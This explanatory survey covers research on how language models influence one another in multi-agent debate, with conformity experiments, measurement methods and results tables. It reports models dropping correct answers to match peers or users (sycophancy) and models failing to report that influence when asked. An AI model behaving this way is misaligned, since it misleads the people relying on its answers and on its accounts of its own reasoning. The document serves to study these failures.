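# Whether language models influence one another's reasoning

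## How one model's text enters another model's reasoning

Peer influence between language models is the effect of one model's text on another's answers or reasoning. It arises when several models work on a task together, for example when they discuss a question as a group or when one checks another's work. An agent is one running copy of a language model that receives messages and answers or acts. The agent under study is called the reader, and a peer is another agent whose message reaches it. Readers often change their answers after receiving a peer's message. Researchers want to know how much of the change the peer caused, what in the message caused it, and whether the reader worked through the problem again or only adopted a new answer.

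### Text as context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, using only what it learned in training and its context, which is the text of the instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation and the tokens it has already produced. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the process repeats to produce a long answer.

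A peer's message influences a model by becoming part of its context. In the ordinary set-up, the two models exchange nothing else, and the reader's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt stating that the model is in a meeting with 19 others and prefers an apple to a banana as a display for the room. The prompt then gives two other people's opinions, one per line, and both name the banana. Controlled experiments are easy to run this way because a researcher doesn't need a second model and can write the peers' lines by hand, delete a sentence or change the speaker's name.

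In most current models, text in one part of the context affects later tokens through attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes attention as a mechanism that helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this route by blocking it. The block removed essentially all of the measured peer influence in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which rely on attention throughout. About a fifth of the influence remained in Qwen3.5-9B, where most layers carry the context forward in a running summary that the block cannot reach.

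Because the model computes probabilities, a peer's effect can be measured before any answer changes. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which are zero for a token that is certain and more negative the less likely the token is. Suppose a reader, on its own, gives its answer B a probability of 0.6 and the peer's answer C a probability of 0.2. After it reads the peer's message, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The reader's most likely answer is still B, but the log-probability of C minus that of B has risen from −1.10 to −0.22. Batra and colleagues call this difference the adoption margin and measure it at the point where the reader is due to give its answer letter. However, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, point out that the length and syntax of a text can skew log-probabilities. They instead asked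 a model each question up to 100 times and counted the answers.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through an interface its developer provides. Researchers need the weights to block attention, so much of the detailed evidence on peer influence comes from small open models, which are far less capable than the leading closed ones.

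Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these steps chains of thought, and calls AI systems that produce them as a result of training reasoning systems. In one of its examples, a model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" to a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Each written step becomes part of the context for the next, so a peer's message can affect the answer directly or through the steps the model writes after reading it. A transcript alone is not enough to tell these two routes apart, because a model may write plausible steps towards an answer that the peer's message had already made the most likely.

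### One round of debate

Much of the research uses a procedure called debate, in which agents answer alone, read each other's responses, and answer again over one or more rounds. Du and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Irving and colleagues had used the word in 2018 for a procedure in which two models argue against each other and a human judge decides. Du's version has no judge or assigned sides.

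Batra and colleagues (2026) ran a version with three copies of the same model as agents. In round 0 each agent answers the question alone, and their answers can differ because the software picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose two agents answer B and one answers C. In round 1 each agent receives the question again, along with its own previous response and the full responses of the other two, and then gives a final answer. The agent that chose C now has two arguments for B from its peers in its context, while each of the others has one for B and one for C. If the agent that chose C switches to B, this counts as a flip, which is any change between an agent's first answer and a later one. The main runs continued for three such rounds, and a longer test on 600 questions ran for twelve. An agent may also flip just because it gets a second turn, so Batra and colleagues ran a reflection control,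 a matched run in which the agents answered again without seeing any peer's response.

Du and colleagues hoped that a "society of minds" would reason better than a single model and state fewer false facts, because the agents would notice errors in one another's work. Du told MIT News in 2023 that models could also learn from the debates and so improve with less human feedback. But Du and colleagues also reported in their 2023 paper that the agents were "agreeable" and that some groups converged on a wrong answer. Batra and colleagues cite later work that credits most of the gains from debate to plain majority voting. They object to treating the agents' final agreement as corroboration. Once agents have read each other's responses, three of them may give the same answer because one agent's answer spread, rather than because each reached it independently.

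### Conformity in people and in models

Psychologists studied a similar situation in people long before language models existed. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described an experiment in which groups of seven to nine college students matched a line on one card with one of three lines on another. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously named a wrong line. People who do the task alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 210 people in Bern. The error rate on the line task was 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money. They also cite an average of 25% across 44 earlier replications.

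The subjects gave Asch different reasons for yielding. Some had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Some did not want to spoil the results, and others took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, drew a distinction that researchers still use. Normative influence is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, as when a person yields to fit in. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality".

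Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's experiment to separate normative from informational influence. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and answered with buttons instead of speaking averaged 5.92. That average rose to 12.47, still behind partitions, when the experimenters told students that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. The errors that remained under anonymity suggested to Deutsch and Gerard that people also treat the judgments of others as evidence. They added that information from "a measuring or computing machine" could influence a person in much the same way, and hardly anyone would call that influence normative. Anonymous students who wrote down their judgments on paper beforehand averaged only 1.37 errors. A debating agent is in a somewhat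 similar position, since its context contains its own earlier answer alongside those of its peers.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's set-up for language models with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly call for reasoning. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered first alone, then in a group after six scripted peers. In the Correct Guidance protocol, all six peers gave the right answer, and in Wrong Guidance, all six gave a wrong one. Two longer protocols added earlier rounds. In the Trust protocol, the peers were right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the final one, and in the Doubt protocol this order was reversed.

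For the misleading protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions a model gets right alone that it then gets wrong in the group. Under Wrong Guidance, it averaged 23.5% across the largest model of each of five series, ranging from 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma2-27B. The averages were 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Under Doubt, however, the peers end on the correct answer, so a model that goes from right to wrong has moved away from them, which is the opposite of conformity in the usual sense. The rate also counts wrong answers that no peer gave.

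Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used a narrower measure of conformity, counting only answers that matched the peers' wrong answer. Their nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-judgment experiment. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, 12 open-weight models conformed in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first. These rates are only loosely comparable with the human figures, because Asch's subjects could see the right answer, while many of the models' questions were hard.

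Bito and colleagues tested whether models yield to peers in order to fit in, using the vote on the banana and the apple, which has no correct answer for the peers to know. Four of six models followed the peers more often when the prompt said that the ballot was named than when it said that the ballot was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but it did respond once the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Bito and colleagues call this normative conformity. The votes do depend on who the prompt says can see them, but this doesn't establish that the models want acceptance. The models learned from human writing, in which people often go along with a group that is watching, and they may simply continue that pattern. The term "conformity" is best used only for the behaviour of moving to an answer that peers hold, whatever the cause.

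When asked, models often fail to report that a group influenced their answers. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers that had conformed to the group's or otherwise changed under its influence. Llama3-70B reported the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. The subjects who yielded in Asch's conformity experiments also underestimated how often they had conformed. A model's explanation is newly generated text, so it is weak evidence of what changed the earlier answer.

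### Peers and users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to align its response with its user's beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing (2025)* gives an example in which a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it answers 6 when the question is neutral. Conformity to peers is similar, but the pressure comes from other agents. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models (2026)* calls conformity "scaled sycophancy" and argues against treating the two as separate phenomena. On this view, five agents in agreement and one authoritative user are both strong signals in the context.

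This is plausible, because in Bito's prompt the peers' opinions arrive inside the user's message, and the model can tell whose opinions they are only from the wording. But even with a single user, models seem to yield for more than one reason. Guo and colleagues let seven models choose among four options, then suggested a fifth, wrong option and asked whether they would switch. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time on average when repeated sampling had always produced the same answer, and 37.6% when it had not. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the switches from consistent answers to training that rewards agreeable answers, and the additional switches to gaps in knowledge. The first explanation is an inference, since they did not vary the training.

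The extra switching under uncertainty resembles informational influence, and a peer's message could plausibly produce it too. But it doesn't prove informational influence, because Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertain people to be more open to both informational and normative influence. It seems safest to use "sycophancy" for deference to users and "conformity" for deference to peers, and to leave open how much their mechanisms overlap.

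### Answer, reasoning and improvement

Three questions are easy to confuse in this field: whether a peer model changes the reading model's answer, whether it changes the reading model's reasoning, and whether the change is an improvement. Evidence on one does not settle the others.

The simplest thing to test is whether a peer's message changes a model's answer, by comparing runs with and without the message. The message's effect on reasoning is harder to test, because the model may adopt the peer's answer and then write an argument for it, or keep its own answer and correct a faulty step without saying so. The written steps can also fail to match the answer, as in a case Weng and colleagues describe under the Doubt protocol, where Llama3-70B reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option.

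*BASIL (2025)*, a work on measuring sycophancy, points out that changing an answer can be rational, since a prompt meant to apply pressure may also contain valid evidence. Two rates help show whether peers improve a reader's answers. Receptivity is how often a reader with a wrong answer accepts a correct one from its peers, and resistance is how often a reader keeps a correct answer when its peers give a wrong one. BenchForm's results show why both are necessary. Qwen2-7B corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when the peers were right but also lost 95.3% of its right answers when the peers were wrong, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Llama3.1-70B lost only 9.2% of its right answers, but it corrected just 12.0% of its wrong ones. Qwen2-72B was more discriminating, with 56.1% corrected and 28.9% lost. Many questions of value have no correct answer, so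 neither rate applies to them. Of the 2,400 questions in Batra and colleagues' benchmark, 700 have no reference answer, and on those a change of stance can show that a peer had influence but not that the reader did better.

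## How an effect of one model on another is measured

Language models often change their answers when asked again, so some flips would happen without any peer. The reflection control is meant to estimate how many, but researchers can use it in more than one way, and their choice can change the apparent size of the effect severalfold.

### Changes without a peer

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Second-round data exist for 1,040 of these, giving 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question. For each pair, the copy answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer. In the reflection control, the prompt contained the question and the copy's own first answer, and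 asked it to reconsider. The stance-only condition added the other four copies' answers, and the full-reasoning condition added both their answers and their reasoning.

In the reflection control, the agents changed 1,923 of the 5,200 answers, or 36.98%. They changed 46.85% when they saw the peers' answers and 50.56% when they also saw the reasoning. The 46.85% figure alone would overstate the peers' influence, because GPT-4o changes more than a third of its answers without seeing theirs. The five copies had disagreed on all of these questions, so the model's answers to them were probably less settled than its answers to the rest.

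Part of this instability is due to chance. Hao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, at which the software should always pick the most probable token, yet GPT-4o's answers still varied. They sent it each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond three times with an identical prompt, and 22.4% of the pairs of responses to the same question gave different answers. The wording of the second request also matters. When GPT-4o was given its previous answer, it changed 8.8% of its answers if told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% if told to "reconsider". A control must therefore use the same instruction as the condition with peers, or researchers will mistake the effect of the instruction for the effect of the peers.

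Reflection controls also differ in what the agent rereads. Hao and colleagues gave the agent only its previous answer, while Batra and colleagues gave it its whole previous response and ran the control for as many rounds as the debate. Neither control shows the agent a rival answer, so neither can separate a peer's influence from the effect of seeing another answer in the prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) addresses this with a no-source condition, in which the prompt states a wrong answer as fact without naming a speaker. In that condition, six open-weight models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked again.

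### Strict conformity

An agent shows strict conformity if it kept its answer in the reflection control but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. In the GPT-4o experiment, 5,200 − 1,923 = 3,277 pairs were stable in the control, and in 960 of these the agent adopted a peer's answer:

strict-conformity rate = strict-conformity flips ÷ pairs stable in the reflection control = 960 ÷ 3,277 = 29.3%

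In another 487 stable pairs, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers but adopted a peer's answer once it could read the reasoning. In 1,687 pairs, it never changed its answer. The remaining 143 fit none of these patterns, mostly because the agent switched to an answer that no peer had given.

Subtracting the reflection flip rate from the stance-only flip rate gives a low figure because the two conditions produce different flips. The difference is 9.87 percentage points, or 513 pairs, which is little more than half the number of strict-conformity flips. In 1,094 pairs the agent changed its answer only when it saw the peers' answers, and in 581 it changed only when it did not see them. In some of those 581 pairs, peers who shared the agent's first answer may have kept it from changing. Subtraction offsets the 581 pairs against the 1,094. For Qwen3-Plus, a model from Alibaba,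 the difference is negative, since it changed 74.07% of its answers in the reflection control and 47.83% after seeing the peers' answers, yet Hao and colleagues counted 169 cases of strict conformity in that model.

The strict rate is also imperfect because it relies on a single reflection call. An agent that kept its answer in that call might have changed it in a second one, so some of the 960 flips are probably due to chance. Because all five agents are copies of one model, a chance flip would often match an answer that a peer had also given. The strict rate can also miss peer influence, because it excludes every agent that changed its answer in the control, including any that the peers would have influenced. Several reflection calls per question would reduce both errors.

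A flip can help or harm, so Hao and colleagues also sorted the changes by whether the agent was right before and after.

| When the agent changed | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reflection control | 1,923 | 452 (23.5%) | 727 (37.8%) | 744 (38.7%) |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 (30.7%) | 349 (36.4%) | 316 (32.9%) |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 (34.1%) | 146 (30.0%) | 175 (35.9%) |

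Corrections outnumber new errors among the strict-conformity flips, but these counts depend on how many agents could have made each kind of change. About a fifth of the 1,466 stable pairs that began with a right answer ended with a wrong one, and about the same share of the 1,811 that began with a wrong answer ended with a right one. But 891 of the agents that began with a wrong answer had no peer with the right one. Of the 920 that did, 38% adopted it. Agents also switch more readily when few peers share their view. After adjusting for this, Hao and colleagues found that agents who saw only their peers' answers adopted right ones 33.1% of the time and wrong ones about 24.4% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore somewhat selective even without any arguments to read. The evidence for other models is more limited. On MMLU-Pro, strict conformity produced 40 corrections and 39 new errors in DeepSeek-V4-Flash,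 and 39 and 37 in Qwen3-Plus.

The control also matters for judging whether debate improves accuracy. The majority vote of the five GPT-4o agents was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions at first, and on 77.35% after the agents had read one another's reasoning. The vote improved by the same small amount, to 77.35%, after the reflection control, which used far less text.

### Resistance and receptivity

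Hao and colleagues used whatever answers the other agents happened to give. Many experimenters write the peers' answers themselves, which lets them decide when the peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, did this with 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered every question alone. Where it had been right, the next prompt said that four other AI assistants all gave the same wrong answer. Where it had been wrong, all four gave the right one. The two rates are:

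resistance = right answers kept ÷ right answers that wrong peers contradicted

receptivity = wrong answers replaced by the peers' right answer ÷ wrong answers that right peers contradicted

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own. Its resistance is 75% if it keeps 60 of those 80 answers when its peers are wrong, and its receptivity is 50% if it corrects 10 of the other 20 when its peers are right.

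When a model abandons a right answer, the change counts as conformity only if the model adopts its peers' answer. It may instead give a wrong answer that no peer gave, or decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, the models kept 20.0% of their right answers and adopted the peers' answer in 71.0% of cases, leaving 9% for the other outcomes.

Lucky guesses lower a model's measured resistance to wrong peers. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing is still right a quarter of the time. The 23 models averaged 36.9% on GPQA-Main, a larger set from the same source as GPQA-Diamond. A model would be expected to get that score if it knew about 16% of the answers and guessed the rest, and about 57% of its right answers would then be guesses. A model that abandons a guess has not given up anything it knew. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked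 separately at right answers that the models had already kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers overturned 34.4% of these on GPQA-Main, compared with 54.8% of all right answers. This suggests that lucky guesses explain a good part of the 54.8%, but not all of it.

Resistance and receptivity scores can also reflect a model's instability rather than another model's influence. In the reflection control of the GPT-4o experiment, the agents abandoned 452 of 1,918 right answers (23.6%) and corrected 727 of 3,282 wrong ones (22.2%). Without a control, the abandoned right answers would have counted as failures of resistance and the corrections as receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo ran no such control and instead relied on which options the models switched to. On MMLU, which is older and easier than MMLU-Pro and has four options per question, when models abandoned a right answer, they switched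 to the option the peers had named 83.6% of the time. Random switching would pick that option a third of the time. This is strong evidence that the message drew the models towards that option, but it doesn't establish that they were responding to peers, since Hu and Qu produced large effects with no speaker.

### Adoption margin

The adoption margin can register an effect that a count of flips misses. If X is the reader's earlier answer and Y is the peer's, it is:

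m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Batra and colleagues add the opening of the final-answer line to the context, which lets them take this measurement before the reader has written anything, partway through its reasoning, or after it has finished reasoning.

The margin m is the logarithm of the odds of Y against X, so adding to m multiplies those odds. When Qwen3.5-9B saw only its peers' final answers, its margin rose by 0.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by e^0.59, or about 1.8. If X had a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.2, the odds would rise from 0.33 to 0.60, and the model would still prefer X. It would prefer Y only if m rose by more than 1.10. The same shift can therefore change one model's answer but not another's, depending on each model's starting margin.

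The margin compares only two options, so it can rise even when the peer's answer has not become more likely. Suppose the probability of X falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because a third option has become more likely, while the probability of Y, the peer's answer, stays at 0.2. The margin then rises from −1.10 to −0.41. The method also needs a fixed set of options, so Batra and colleagues left out questions with numeric answers when they used it to find when a reader settles on its new answer.

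The timing of the measurement also matters. Hao and colleagues recorded the probability of GPT-4o's answer letter after the model had written out its reasoning. The average was 91.7% for right first answers and 87.1% for wrong ones. They warn against treating such figures as the model's uncertainty before it reasoned. A model that has already written several sentences in favour of B can be expected to give the letter B a high probability.

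### Repeated sampling

Researchers can also estimate how likely a model is to give an answer by asking it many times. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between two labels for short texts, such as "sarcastic" or "literal". Each model labelled a text ten times alone and explained each choice. The researchers then showed the model one of its own labels and another model's opposing label, with the explanation for each, and asked for a new label. They did this ten times for each direction of influence they could test.

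shift towards a label = share of runs with that label after reading the peer − share of runs with it alone

Suppose a reader model working alone labels a remark sarcastic in 2 of 10 runs. When its earlier answer was "literal" and a peer's argument supports "sarcastic", it labels the remark sarcastic in 9 of 10 runs, a shift of 0.7. In the reverse test, where its earlier answer was "sarcastic" and the peer's argument supports "literal", the share of "literal" labels rises from 0.8 to 1.0, a shift of 0.2. The influence score for this remark is the sum of the two shifts, 0.9 out of a possible 1. If the reader gives the same label in every run alone, only one direction can be tested. The score for a pair of models is an average over many texts.

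Sometimes a reader becomes more likely to give its old label after reading an argument against it. Laustsen and colleagues put these negative shifts into a separate backfiring score, because in a single average they would cancel out shifts towards the peer. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B read messages from Llama-3.3-70B about sarcasm, the influence score was 0.13 and the backfiring score was −0.58.

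The baseline is the reader's first set of answers rather than a second set given without a peer, so the score includes any effect of asking the reader to reconsider. Laustsen and colleagues also tested peers that agreed with the reader, and found that the reader then hardly ever changed its label. This is some evidence that reconsidering has little effect by itself, but an agreeing peer gives the reader a reason to keep its label, which asking it to reconsider without a peer would not.

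Ten runs are also few for a single text. A label that a model gives 5% of the time will be absent from ten runs about 60% of the time, so a reader that looks certain may not be. This random error largely averages out over thousands of texts. A bigger problem is that Laustsen and colleagues weighted every possible combination of the two models' first labels equally, however rare. The scores are useful for comparing pairs of models, but they do not estimate how often a reader would yield in ordinary use. For two copies of the same model, the scores cover only texts that the model labels inconsistently, which for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.4% of the sarcasm texts.

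Repeated sampling can also show whether an answer that a model adopts from others was new to it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes words that a model wrote in at least 5% of its trials alone from words it never wrote alone. When other participants' answers make a word of the first kind more frequent, they may have resolved the model's uncertainty between options it already found plausible, which the paper labels informational influence. It treats adopting a word of the second kind as closer to normative influence. That label is questionable, because a model can also take an unfamiliar answer as evidence. The distinction is still useful, because the model might have given a familiar answer by chance without seeing the others.

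### Realized weight

When agents give numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a reader moves as well as whether it moves. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, uses the realized weight:

realized weight = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (peer's estimate − old estimate)

The weight a model gives a peer's estimate is the change in its own estimate divided by the initial gap between the two. If a model gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, is shown a peer's estimate of 80% and moves to 60%, the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The weight is 1 if the model adopts the peer's estimate and 0 if it stays at 40%. If the model drops to 30%, away from the peer's estimate, the weight is −10 ÷ 40 = −0.25.

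Dhayalkar tested eight open models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were common myths and 15 were uncertain. The prompt presented the earlier estimate as the model's own, then quoted another participant's. To avoid sampling noise, Dhayalkar averaged the two-digit numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities.

The formula is unreliable when the two estimates are close together. If the reader moves from 40% to 45% and the peer's estimate is 42%, the weight is 2.5. If the peer's estimate is 80%, the same move gives a weight of 0.125. Dhayalkar therefore calculated weights only where the estimates were at least 30 points apart.

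Between 4.7% and 24.2% of these weights were negative, depending on the model. Dhayalkar calls this active repulsion, but the formula also counts changes that the model would have made without a peer. For example, a reader at 40% might fall to 20% if simply asked to reconsider. If it is instead shown a peer's estimate of 80% and ends at 30%, its weight is −0.25, even though the peer has pulled it up by ten points. Dhayalkar ran a no-peer control and used it for a related statistic, the share of updates that landed outside the range between the two estimates. For Llama-3.1-8B, this share fell from 41.4% to 3.7% when Dhayalkar counted only updates that went against the model's drift without a peer. Such drift may well explain some of the negative weights too.

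### Changes behind the same answer

All of these measures start from a choice, a label or a number, so they can miss a change in reasoning that leaves the answer the same. Suppose a reader answers B before and after reading its peers, but replaces a sound argument for B with a peer's faulty one. The reader has not flipped, and it counts as resistant if B is correct. The adoption margin might move, but it would not show which argument the reader now accepts. The measures also describe only one reader at a time. Measuring a loss of independence across a group requires a different kind of statistic, such as the effective number of independent voters.

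Researchers have begun to examine the text around the answer. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports a "reasoning collapse" in which agents write no identifiable reasoning steps after a debate. In a test on 100 questions, this happened with 5.0% of the agents counted as agreeing after one round of ordinary debate, compared with 0.3% under a procedure that required each agent to state a claim and a ground for it. The paper interprets missing steps as a mark of sycophantic agreement. An agent could also have worked out the answer without writing the steps down, so missing steps suggest sycophantic agreement but don't prove it.

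*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a model to grade how far a reply agrees with a peer's contribution, on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. This grade is separate from the reply's answer to a survey question. A reply that opposes the peer's position on balance but accepts meaningful parts of its case is graded "leaning disagree", so the grade can record a concession that the survey answer does not show.

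In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked four open-weight models for answers of one to three sentences instead of an option letter, so an answer could shift partially, for instance by adopting part of a false claim or dropping a caveat. Each model answered alone and then answered again, either with no new information or after reading the views of six named people. The researchers used a separate language classifier to estimate the probability that an answer supported a particular false claim. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this probability averaged 14.2% when the models answered again with no new information, 32.6% when all six people made the false claim, and 9.0% when all six were right. Relative to the no-peer baseline, the wrong peers had a larger effect than the correct ones.

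### When a model scores the answers

Free-text answers need a reader to score them, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. If the judge sees the whole discussion, a drop in the score could mean that the answer got worse, that the peers' messages influenced the judge, or both.

Guerra and colleagues separated these possibilities by having judges rate the same answer twice on a scale from 1 to 5. In the blind rating, the judge saw only the question and the answer. In the informed rating, it also saw what the six people had said. The judges were the four models that had served as agents, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini added for TruthfulQA. To allow for strict and lenient judges, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which a rating depends on:

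a × (quality of the answer − s) + g × d

Here a is how sharply a judge distinguishes good answers from bad, and s is how strict it is. The last term applies only to informed ratings. In that term, d is 1 if all six people were right, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong, and g is the judge's response to seeing them, which would be zero if seeing them made no difference.

The judges responded in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, g was 0.637 for Mistral-7B, which tended to rate answers higher when it could see right peers and lower when it could see wrong ones. It was negative for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Using Mistral as an informed judge would therefore overestimate the damage from wrong peers, and using Gemma would underestimate it, for the same answers. Because g doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the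 peers, a positive value doesn't mean that the judge was following them.

Blind ratings avoid this problem but are not necessarily accurate. The four open-weight judges agreed only weakly on the same answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Guerra and colleagues also had them rate answers known to be right or wrong. The judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when they weren't shown the benchmark's correct answer, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they were. These judges are small models, and stronger ones may well do better, but an experimenter would have to run the same check to find out. Guerra and colleagues recommend running it before relying on the scores, and reporting each judge's results separately. The check is harder to run for questions of value, because there are no answers known to be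 right.

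## Whether the answer or the argument moves the reader

A peer's message in a debate usually contains an answer and an argument for it. If the answer alone moves the reader, debate works much like a vote in which the agents can see one another's votes. If the argument moves the reader, agents could correct one another's mistakes, provided they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by deleting parts of a message, or by keeping the answer fixed and changing the argument.

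### Splitting a peer's message

Batra and colleagues prepared four versions of what the reader saw in the first exchange of their debates, using only cases where at least one peer disagreed with the reader. The full version contained the peers' responses as written. The answer-only version kept just the last line of each response, which states the chosen option. The reasoning-only version deleted only that line. The no-peer version was the message from the reflection control. For each version, they measured how far the adoption margin rose above its no-peer level.

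On Qwen3.5-9B, the margin rose by 0.59 with the answers alone, by 1.31 with the reasoning alone and by 1.95 with the full responses. The reasoning alone therefore multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by about 3.7, compared with 1.8 for the answers alone. A reader that starts out favouring its own answer by three to one would change it after the average reasoning-only shift, but not after the average answer-only shift. Batra and colleagues express the comparison as a reasoning share:

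reasoning share = effect of reasoning alone ÷ (effect of answer alone + effect of reasoning alone) = 1.31 ÷ 1.90 = 69%

Qwen's share varied little by subject, from 66% on knowledge questions to 70% on values and 72% on safety. Gemma-4-E4B's share was 60% overall and 68.4% on values questions. The only figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 65.8%, on values questions.

Models with similar shares can be influenced by very different amounts. The full message moved Gemma's margin by 5.23, nearly three times as far as Qwen's. Gemma's figures imply that the bare answer moved its margin by about 2.3, more than the full message moved Qwen's. The bare answer's effect also depends on the question. It moved Qwen's margin by 2.1 on problems from academic subjects and by zero on scenarios that test whether a model behaves deceptively.

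The separate effects of the answer and the reasoning do not always add up to the effect of the full message. On Qwen they nearly do (0.59 + 1.31 = 1.90), but on Gemma their sum exceeds the full effect by 0.43, and on Llama it falls short by 0.69. The excess on Gemma suggests that the parts overlap. If a peer's reasoning already makes its answer obvious, the final line adds little, and summing the effects counts the same information twice. The shortfall on Llama suggests that the parts reinforce each other, perhaps because a clearly stated answer makes a long argument for it easier to follow. The experiment didn't test these explanations, and Batra and colleagues conclude only that the interaction differs between models. The reasoning share is therefore not the percentage of the full message's influence that comes from reasoning. For Gemma, the two parts are about 43% and 65% of the full effect,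 a total of 108%.

The reasoning-only version probably also overstates the effect of the argument, because deleting the last line does not remove every mention of the answer. For example, a response may still contain "so option C must be right" halfway through. Comparing the full and answer-only versions avoids this problem, because both state the answer. In that comparison, the rest of the response added 1.36 to Qwen's margin, but the increase could come from the argument, the repetition of the answer or the greater length.

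### One wrong answer presented in four ways

Hao and colleagues kept the peer's answer fixed and varied the support for it. Each prompt gave GPT-4o a question, a right answer labelled as its own earlier one, and a wrong answer from a single peer. In the bare-stance condition, the peer gave only its answer. In the assertion condition, it also said that the answer was correct. In the generic-text condition, it added two paragraphs that could accompany any answer to any question, with phrases such as "this option exactly matches that main idea". In the specific-argument condition, it added plausible but wrong reasoning about the question itself, written by GPT-5.4. For a patient with a painful sinus infection, for example, the reasoning was that an immune disorder was the cause because the ears and throat were affected too.

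Every condition used the same 500 cases, drawn from 100 questions. Hao and colleagues then gave the same prompts to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare stance | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
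| Specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the answer most often when the message gave a specific argument for it. Compared with generic text, the specific argument raised adoption by 8.8 percentage points in GPT-4o, 25.4 in DeepSeek and 18.0 in Qwen. The other changes to the message had no consistent effect across models. Saying that the answer was correct raised Qwen's adoption by 14.4 points but GPT-4o's by only 0.4. Replacing that assertion with generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption by 13.4 points, made no clear difference to Qwen's and lowered DeepSeek's by 12.0. DeepSeek was right more often after the generic text (85.8%) than after the bare stance (77.6%). It may treat an empty justification as evidence against the answer, but the experiment cannot show why its adoption fell.

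GPT-4o's response to generic text also varied between runs. In a rerun on 145 of the cases, with different prompts and messages, the generic text beat the assertion by only 2.1 points, within the margin of error. In another version with 500 cases, it beat the bare stance by 2.0 points. The specific argument still beat the generic text in these runs, by 22.1 and 12.2 points.

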